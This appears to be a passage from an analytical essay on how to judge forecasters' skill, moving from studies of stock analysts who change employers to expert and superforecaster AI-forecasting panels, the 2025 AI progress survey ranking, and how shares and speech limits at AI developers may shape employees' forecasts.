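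One alternative explanation is that new employers assign analysts unfamiliar companies. Nguyen's main test avoids this problem by using only companies that an analyst covered both before and after the move. In Hong and Kubik's data, about 28% of the companies that a mover covered the next year were new to her, only slightly more than the 26% for analysts who stayed.

Selection is harder to deal with. Nguyen matched each mover's forecast with one for the same company by a non-mover with a similar workload, a similar tendency to herd and an employer of similar size. Movers still became less bold, published later and revised less. But when Nguyen split the analysts by how bold they had been before, the boldest became less bold after a move and the least bold became bolder. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, but it is a less plausible explanation for why both groups published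 later.

Analysts who moved with at least two colleagues showed no significant delay in publishing and no fall in revisions, so familiar colleagues probably save a newcomer time. But they lost about as much boldness as analysts who moved alone. That loss may come from caution in front of a new employer, a career concern, and not just from a shortage of time.

To reduce the influence of the analyst's own choice, Nguyen repeated the test on 256 analysts who took jobs elsewhere after one of 25 brokerage mergers. Nguyen excluded the six months on either side of the merger, and herding still increased. Excluding those months removes some of the bias from anticipating a move, but Lourie found bias over a whole year. Some of these analysts will also have chosen to leave, and Nguyen cites evidence that better forecasters are more likely to leave after a merger.

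### Separating the person from the firm

An analyst's accuracy depends partly on her employer, which may supply data, assistants and introductions to company managers. In *On the Performance of Financial Analysts*, Hwang, Liberti and Sturgess (2013) argue that it is hard to separate the employer's contribution from the analyst's by studying ordinary job changes, because most of them are promotions or demotions. They instead studied mergers of brokerage houses, in which many analysts keep their jobs while the organisation around them changes.

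Hwang and colleagues compared analysts' forecast errors before and after 87 mergers between 1994 and 2005. For each earnings announcement, they took the analyst's absolute error as a percentage of the share price and subtracted the average error of analysts whom the merger didn't affect. The average error was 0.232% of the share price, and the mergers reduced it by 0.003 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that most of an analyst's performance comes from the analyst and would carry over to a new employer.

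The mergers may have changed too little to test this. The average number of analysts at a brokerage rose from 74 to 81, and the number of companies covered from 665 to 736. A near-zero effect from a 10% increase is weak evidence about the effect of moving from a small regional firm to Goldman Sachs. Errors fell significantly where a merger greatly increased the number of companies covered or brought in more accurate colleagues.

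The analysts who remained after a merger were also a selected group. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, notes that when both brokerages have an analyst covering the same company, the one at the acquired brokerage often loses her job.

Other research suggests that employers matter more. Nguyen cites work by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, who found that star analysts could take only part of what made them successful to a new firm. The two results are compatible because a merger mostly adds to an analyst's surroundings, while an analyst who moves loses them. Some of the stars' decline after moving may also be regression to the mean.

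Hwang and colleagues ran another test using 3,201 mergers between companies that analysts cover. The merged company is harder to forecast than the buyer was, so errors rose for everyone. They rose by 0.073 percentage points for analysts who had covered only the buyer and had no colleague covering the other company. Analysts with such a colleague did no better: their errors rose by 0.092 points, which was not significantly different. Errors rose by only 0.036 points for analysts who had covered both companies. A colleague's knowledge seemed to help only if the two analysts worked in the same place.

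The advantage of covering both companies belongs to the person and would go with her to a new employer, but much of it is probably information about one company. It would not help her to forecast a merger between two companies she had never studied. An estimate of what belongs to the person therefore includes more than skill:

person effect = skill + usual information + usual effort + usual shading

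Here "usual" means whatever stays the same wherever she works. If an analyst adds 3 cents to every forecast under every employer, those 3 cents are part of her person effect and do not affect β. The person effect measures accuracy only if the equation uses absolute errors, squared errors or a proper score. Shore estimates person effects from analysts' earnings forecasts, about 311 per analyst, and interprets them as roughly a measure of optimism.

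Separating person effects from firm effects in one equation also requires analysts who change firms. If nobody moves between two firms, a researcher could add 0.02 to the person effect of everyone at one firm, subtract 0.02 from that firm's effect, and fit the data equally well. A single mover makes the two firms comparable, but the comparison then depends entirely on that analyst, who may have moved after a lucky year.

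A person effect comes closest to measuring skill when the forecaster has answered many varied questions that require only public information, has worked for several employers with different interests, and has changed employers for reasons unrelated to her recent results. Stock analysts rarely meet all these conditions.

An accurate record can be misleading when forecasts influence outcomes. Shore studied cases where the consensus forecast for a company changed only because a brokerage merger left it with a more or less optimistic set of analysts. A rise of one standard deviation in the forecast raised the company's reported earnings by about one standard deviation, entirely through accounting adjustments. If this is right, optimistic analysts help cause the earnings that later make them look accurate, and they would lose that advantage on questions whose outcomes a company's managers can't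 adjust.

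## Experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has given different kinds of forecaster the same questions under the same prize rules, whereas studies of stock analysts follow one kind of forecaster through different jobs. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI and other threats to humanity. One of the institute's posts lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another lists the reverse.

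Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the forecasters, the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds over four months of debate.

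The difference between the groups reflects who took part as well as what they knew. AI researchers who thought the danger from AI was a silly subject had little reason to spend months on it. Readers discussing the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave danger.

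### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
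| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of the error on all four questions, so the four results count as little more than a single result, to which the experts gave about three times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' combined probability would be about 65 times the superforecasters'.

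The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts' better record on AI, a field that is speeding up, may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, which makes forecasts less accurate when a field has stalled.

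Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat two rules that require no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

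The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. A skilled forecaster has little chance to stand out on such questions, so a tie on them is weak evidence of equal skill. The number of questions was also small. If the gap between two groups' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier examples, the smallest average gap that can be reliably detected with 38 independent questions is about 0.07. Superforecasters led trained teams by about 0.045 in the Good Judgment tournament, so a lead of that size would probably have gone undetected here.

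### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The short-run results therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, although researchers had hoped they would.

With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, so the result is compatible with a weak relationship. It is also compatible with a stronger one that luck has blurred. If only a share R of the variation in accuracy scores is stable, then

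observed correlation = true correlation × √R

Suppose the true correlation between lasting accuracy and belief in AI risk is 0.30. Researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.21 if R is 50%, which they could probably detect, but only 0.09 if R is 10%, which they could not distinguish from zero. R is probably low here because there were few questions and forecasters could score well on many of them by assuming that nothing would change. The null result is therefore evidence against a strong link between short-run scores and long-run beliefs, but it provides little evidence about whether those beliefs are moderately linked to underlying skill.

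A clear correlation would not have shown much either. People who expected rapid AI progress did well on the AI questions, and many of them presumably also worry more about AI. If most of the scored questions had been about AI, the worried forecasters would have looked skilled because of a single surprise, the speed of AI progress.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Experts therefore thought a "yes" nine times as likely as superforecasters did, but superforecasters thought a "no" only 1.09 times as likely as experts did, so if AGI doesn't arrive, we will learn almost nothing about which group was better.

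Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was less risk that an outcome would embarrass them. But someone who sincerely expects AI to look ordinary until 2030 and become dangerous later would make the same forecasts.

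Weak discussion may also explain the failure to converge. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow comment threads, hastily written notes and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Nobody had tested whether experts and superforecasters react the same way, though a member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect. A change like this comes from the question's format, so it reflects neither skill nor shading.

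### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The bonus for predicting other participants' forecasts comes from reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser can pay them the same week, even if the question concerns the year 2100. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains.

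Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on more than one answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the modelling, and that everyone who does it reaches the same number, only 500 million remains stable. The condition that everyone reaches the same number is hard to meet on AI risk, where experts and superforecasters remained far apart after months of work.

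The incentive to conform shows up in a simple version of their model. Let p be what a forecaster believes, m the median she expects from the other group, and π the weight of the prize relative to her own wish to be right. She chooses the report q that minimises

(q − p)² + π(q − m)²

which gives q = (p + πm)/(1 + π). If she believes 30% and expects the others to say 30%, she reports 30%. If she expects them to say 10% and π is 4, she reports 14%.

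Private information creates this situation. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read a useful article in a language few others know. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%, so she may as well use it. The remedy doesn't work for an AI developer's unreleased test results, which nobody on the other team can look up, so an employee who has seen them would earn more by forecasting as if she hadn't.

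Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could win $100 for accuracy, the second could win $100 for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random draw for the same prize. Median error, on a standardised scale where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the draw group. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

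For a question about next month's oil price, predicting a good forecaster's answer is nearly as useful as predicting the price. People can look up recent figures on such questions and have little reason to think the panel will share a large error. The experiment can't show what happens when people do have reason to expect a large shared error.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19, and were paid for matching the other team. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But the payment and a shared reading of the same epidemiological models both encourage agreement, so the agreement doesn't prove that the forecasts were accurate. Their combined forecast was about 110,000 deaths in 2021 under existing policies, but the United States had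 recorded nearly 317,000 that year by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their exact beliefs, by 15% on average.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard" and recommend caution in using them. They propose asking each forecaster for two numbers on each long-run question: her own estimate and a prediction of the other team's median. This frees her own estimate from the pressure to conform, but she receives no reward for making it honest before the outcome is known.

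In the 2022 tournament, participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose views happen to lie near the middle of the group will predict the group well without knowing more about AI. The result therefore doesn't show that better judges are less worried. Like proxy scoring, this method can give high scores to people whose opinions are typical, whether or not those opinions are accurate.

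### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's second large project collects forecasts roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, whose 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, in 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%.

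Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. This is only weak evidence against the idea that working in the industry shifts a forecast, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave forecasts ten points higher than they would have given elsewhere, the industry group's average would rise by only 2.6 points, and its median might hardly move. A test of how employers affect forecasts would have to separate those 20 from the other 56.

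The institute corrected its description of one result from 2025. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and the first version of the paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. Readers pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as closest to reality. Suppose Ruth is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", while Daniel thinks there is a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both can answer 23%, although Ruth is sure that "rapid" will be a minority view. The institute accepted the criticism and in November 2025 changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

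The April and May 2026 survey used a better-formed question. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance and, if this happens, a median year of 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

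The year 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI will arrive. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. The experts' 75% point, under the same assumption, was 2065, so this person's overall chance would reach 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters may have responded faster to the news, which would be a mark of skill, or they may have moved more because they started lower. Nine months of shared news roughly halved the gap between the groups,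 from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2022, by contrast, four months of paid persuasion had changed few minds, though on different questions.

Many of the panel's forecasts run to 2030 or beyond, but one in the 2026 survey could be checked sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a human. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

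Both groups underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and the METR result, with more than seven months of the year left, suggests that they did so again in 2026. Comparing the groups with each other does not reveal an error they share, so they can look equally skilled when both are badly wrong.

### Interests that equal payments leave in place

Equal prizes remove only the differences in what the organiser pays. A panellist may also own shares in an AI company, run a charity that raises money to reduce AI risk, or have a book to sell, and these outside interests may differ on average between experts and superforecasters.

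Reciprocal payments do nothing about an interest that everyone shares. Give each forecaster in the model above the reward from Daniel's newsletter, b times q, so that she now minimises

(q − p)² + π(q − m)² − bq

Suppose all the forecasters believe the probability is 30%, b is 0.2 and π is 4. If only one of them has the outside reward, the others report 30% and she reports 30% + b/(2(1 + π)), or 32%. She would have reported 40% without the prize, so the prize removes most of her shading. If everyone has the outside reward, each expects the others to shade too. Setting q equal to m gives q = p + b/2, so they all report 40%, however large the prize is. Two panels of AI company employees, or two panels of people whose careers depend on concern about AI, could therefore agree closely and collect their bonuses while both were shading.

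Superforecasters have interests of their own. The panel's fifth survey, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of human and AI forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog summary left out nuances in the full report. It also repeated its view that superforecasters working with AI produce the best results. The institute has since reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the leading systems' results are more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

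The objection may be sound, but a company in that business would have reason to make it even if it were wrong. The superforecasters on the panel were also estimating when a machine would match the skill they are known for. We can't tell from their record in geopolitics whether that affected their answers, because those questions had no bearing on the value of being a superforecaster.

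## The 2025 AI forecasting survey and its individual ranking

The Forecasting Research Institute compares groups of forecasters, whereas AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, has ranked individuals. It used a survey on how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers promoted it through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks.

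The survey had eleven questions. Five were about the best score any AI would reach on a benchmark (a standard test), and four were about whether OpenAI would report higher levels of risk from its models. The other two were about the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. Respondents could skip any question. On the numerical ones, they could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

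Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The ranking therefore mostly compares people with a similar outlook. The published results group respondents by timeline, perceived risk and experience but not by employer, so they can't be used to check whether staff at AI developers forecast differently from other respondents.

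### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the seven numerical questions. The last column is the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
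| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

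The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. A later correction raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, doubling the median forecast's error to nearly 13 points. The coverage figure for OSWorld may date from before the correction.

Some of the errors stemmed from outdated figures that the organisers gave respondents. They listed 35% as the best Cybench score, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Their revenue baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the printed baseline. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old figure could account for about 40% of the error. A respondent who happened to know the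 newer numbers had an advantage that came from information rather than skill.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome. This is limited evidence of good calibration because each question has only one outcome, so all 111 revenue intervals were checked against the same figure. If revenue had reached $16 billion, most of them would probably have contained it, and the same people would have looked too cautious. Also, only 35% to 39% of the people who answered a question gave a valid interval for it, and they may have been the more careful ones.

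The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk level for cybersecurity would rise and a 65% chance for model autonomy, and both rose. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks also rose, though the median forecast was only 30%. The organisers voided the question on persuasion because OpenAI stopped tracking it. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the CBRN question too, since OpenAI had changed how it measured those risks, but the final results count it as a "yes". A respondent who said 30% therefore received a Brier score of 0.49 on a question that would have gone unscored if voided.

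People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but were about as accurate. Their mean score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time (p = 0.39). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly −0.09 to +0.24. This interval is too narrow because it treats respondents as independent, although the same five outcomes determined everyone's score.

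*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, notes that these results would "naively" put human-level AI on track for 2030. Epoch AI explains that this is naive because forecasters disagree about how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects human-level AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, and a crucial reason is that Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to that progress. Someone with Erdil's view could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

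### The ranking and the release of o3

Lifland left himself off the leaderboard because he decided how to resolve the questions and score the answers. The announcement by AI Futures Project doesn't give the scoring formula, but the scores centre near zero and range from about −6 to 2, which suggests that the formula compares each forecaster's errors with everyone else's.

A simple method of this kind takes the average error on a question, subtracts the forecaster's own error, divides by the standard deviation of the errors, and averages the results over the questions the forecaster answered. If the average error is 15 points and the standard deviation is 10, a perfect forecast scores 1.5 and one that is off by 75 points scores −6. Under such a method, people lose nothing on average by skipping a question where they expect to do no better than others. About a quarter of respondents skipped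 the revenue question.

Relative scores like these still favour people who answer late. About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Of the 413 people in the ranking, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after. According to Epoch AI, the early group's median for FrontierMath was around 30 points too low and the later group's around 10 points too high, implying medians of roughly 11% and 51%. The overall median of 40% was accurate because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions.

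Suppose Ruth and Daniel would always give the same forecast if they answered on the same day, but Ruth answers 11% in mid-December and Daniel answers 51% in January. His error is about a third of hers, although he is no better at forecasting. Later news didn't help on every question. Binksmith and colleagues report that people were generally more bullish after o3, and on SWE-bench Verified the typical forecast was already too bullish.

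The published ranks suggest that answering late was an advantage overall. AI Futures Project reports where three of its staff placed, both in the full ranking and among people who answered in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and eighth among the early respondents, so the top 41 included only eight early respondents. If early respondents had been spread evenly through the ranking, about 14 would have been in the top 41, and chance alone would produce eight or fewer less than 5% of the time. The two groups may also have differed in ability, since nobody assigned people to answer early or late.

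The same arithmetic shows when the better-known forecasters answered. Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th among late respondents, so only two early respondents made the top 16. Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and eighth among late respondents, so those two were both in the top ten. One was Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, who registered her answers on 13 December and came third. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th, so he must have answered after o3, with more information than Cotra had.

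Ranking the two groups separately removes most of this unfairness, though someone who answered in mid-January still had more news than someone who answered on Christmas Eve. Scoring everyone's forecasts at a single moment removes all of it. Metaculus' *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024), a version of one of the survey's questions, has a spot score for 9 December 2024, but only 16 people forecast on that question.

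### Ten questions on one subject

With the persuasion question void, the ranking rests on at most ten questions about the same industry in the same year. If each question's score has variance σ² and any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

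m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, only an illustrative value, ten questions carry as much information as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. If ρ is 0.1, the ten questions are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones.

The correlation that matters is between a forecaster's luck on one question and their luck on others. Binksmith and colleagues found that most answers were positively correlated, so people who expected high scores on one benchmark usually expected them on others. A year of surprisingly fast progress would therefore improve all these people's forecasting results together. In 2025 the surprises partly cancelled, because AI did better than the median forecast on Cybench and worse on SWE-bench Verified. That helps explain why people with early and late timelines had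 similar forecasting results.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition gives a rough idea of how well a high rank on so few questions predicts future scores. Its volunteers' scores in two half-seasons, with about seven questions in each, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40. Correcting for test length lowers this to about 0.2 for a test equivalent to 2.7 questions. If scores follow a bell curve, Cotra's third place out of 413 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and Wildeford's 14th place is about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.2, the best guesses for their next scores are about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations above average, or somewhere around 130th and 150th place.

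Those guesses are based only on the ranking, and a longer record would be much better evidence. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists its author's places in a series of contests. The author came second out of 838 in the last quarter of 2023 and 552nd out of 709 in the next quarter. Either result alone would be misleading, but the author finished in the top 7% in seven of the eight contests with a listed place, which is hard to explain by luck.

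Combining several forecasters' results is less informative when they think alike. Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo all finished in the top tenth, which would happen by luck one time in 1,000 if their results were independent. But they are colleagues, and all three did particularly well on the same two questions, Cybench and public concern. One shared view that turned out to be right could have raised all three rankings.

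A leaderboard can show this uncertainty. When Metaculus ranked its own forecasting bots on 327 questions, it showed a 95% confidence interval beside each average score. Intervals based on only ten related questions would be far wider, and many people's would probably overlap with Cotra's.

### Cotra's review and the 2026 survey

Cotra reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and, to a lesser degree, public concern. She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She still came third because most people made similar mistakes, and her revenue forecast was slightly better than the median. Her rank is evidence that she was less wrong than others in the survey, even though she was badly wrong about revenue.

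Her review also shows how hard it is to diagnose an error afterwards. She first blamed the error on having read the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which did come to about $17 billion, instead of December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Then she realised that she must have reached her number by multiplying the organisers' baseline, which was already annualised, so the misreading would have made no difference. This is her own reconstruction a year later, but her score alone would have given no reason to ask whether she had misread the question.

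The second edition of the survey closed on 25 January 2026. AI Futures Project says it covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", which usually means how much AI improves what people can do. The questions are again optional, so uneven participation will remain a problem. The main benefit of the new edition is a second set of answers from anyone who took part in both editions.

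If the same people do well in both years, some of the differences in accuracy between forecasters are lasting. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the two years' results with 80% probability takes about 195 repeat participants, nearly half the number in the first ranking. A correlation could also come from a lasting outlook, because optimists will do well twice if AI beats expectations in both years. Researchers could check for this by measuring how far each person's forecasts tend to fall above or below everyone else's, then testing whether the most accurate people are still ahead after subtracting that difference.

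However, a forecaster may not keep erring in the same direction. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best measured result at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Within about two months, she called her software forecasts much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). A reader who had lowered her new forecasts because her 2025 benchmark forecasts were bullish would have made them less accurate.

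She also made ten forecasts about particular tasks and expected to get about eight right. Even if her confidence was exactly justified and the forecasts were independent, getting six or all ten right would be unsurprising. Some of the forecasts are also hard to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she decided that her forecast about AI and top mathematics journals had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

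Cotra was working at METR by the time of her first reassessment. Repeat participants who change jobs between surveys may be the most useful, because their forecasts can be compared before and after the move, as with the stock analysts who changed employer. To make this comparison, the organisers would have to record where each person worked and the date they answered.

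## What employment at an AI developer does to a forecast

A researcher who joins an AI developer usually gets shares in the company, sees its test results early, and has to follow rules about what she may say in public. If her forecasts then differ from outsiders', the reason could be any of these, or the beliefs that led her to apply for the job.

### Equity

Shares in an AI developer are worth more when investors expect fast progress, so an employee who owns some has a reason to publish early dates. For most employees, this incentive is weak. If an employee with $1 million in shares published a bold forecast that raised the company's value by 0.01%, she would gain $100, and few researchers could move the value even that much. The incentive is stronger for the handful of people whose forecasts investors follow.

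Equity may affect what employees believe more than what they report. Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said that what staff consider a reasonable view depends on what the majority thinks and on "the incentives that the people are under". If he is right, Ruth may sincerely come to expect faster progress because her colleagues do and because she likes the idea. She would then give the same number in a confidential survey as in public, so comparing the two would not reveal the effect.

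When a researcher pays for accuracy, equity can push forecasts the other way. Suppose Ruth believes there is a 50% chance that AI will automate most programming by 2030. Her total wealth will be $4 million if it does and $1 million if it doesn't, and an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to her when she has four times the money. If she receives a small payment based on her Brier score, she minimises

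0.25 × p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which gives q = 0.25p/(0.25p + 1 − p). With p = 0.5, she reports 20%. In effect she is buying insurance against the outcome in which her shares do badly. Making the payment smaller doesn't help, because the distortion depends on her wealth and not on the size of the payment. A study that paid employees and outsiders under the same proper scoring rule could therefore make the employees look more sceptical than they are.

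### Limits on speech

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back any such shares. Within about a week, OpenAI had dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

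A former employee bound by such a promise could still name a year for AGI, but she would have been risking her savings if she added that the company wasn't ready. Readers were therefore less likely to hear forecasts that came with reasons unflattering to the company.

The withdrawal allows an unusually clean comparison. People who had left OpenAI a year earlier learned nothing new about its models that week, but they suddenly had much less to lose by speaking freely. An immediate change in their forecasts would suggest that they had been holding back. The main complication is that the news coverage also made criticism of OpenAI more welcome, which created a separate incentive.

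Current employees may also need approval to publish. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI who chose to leave the company, told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial.

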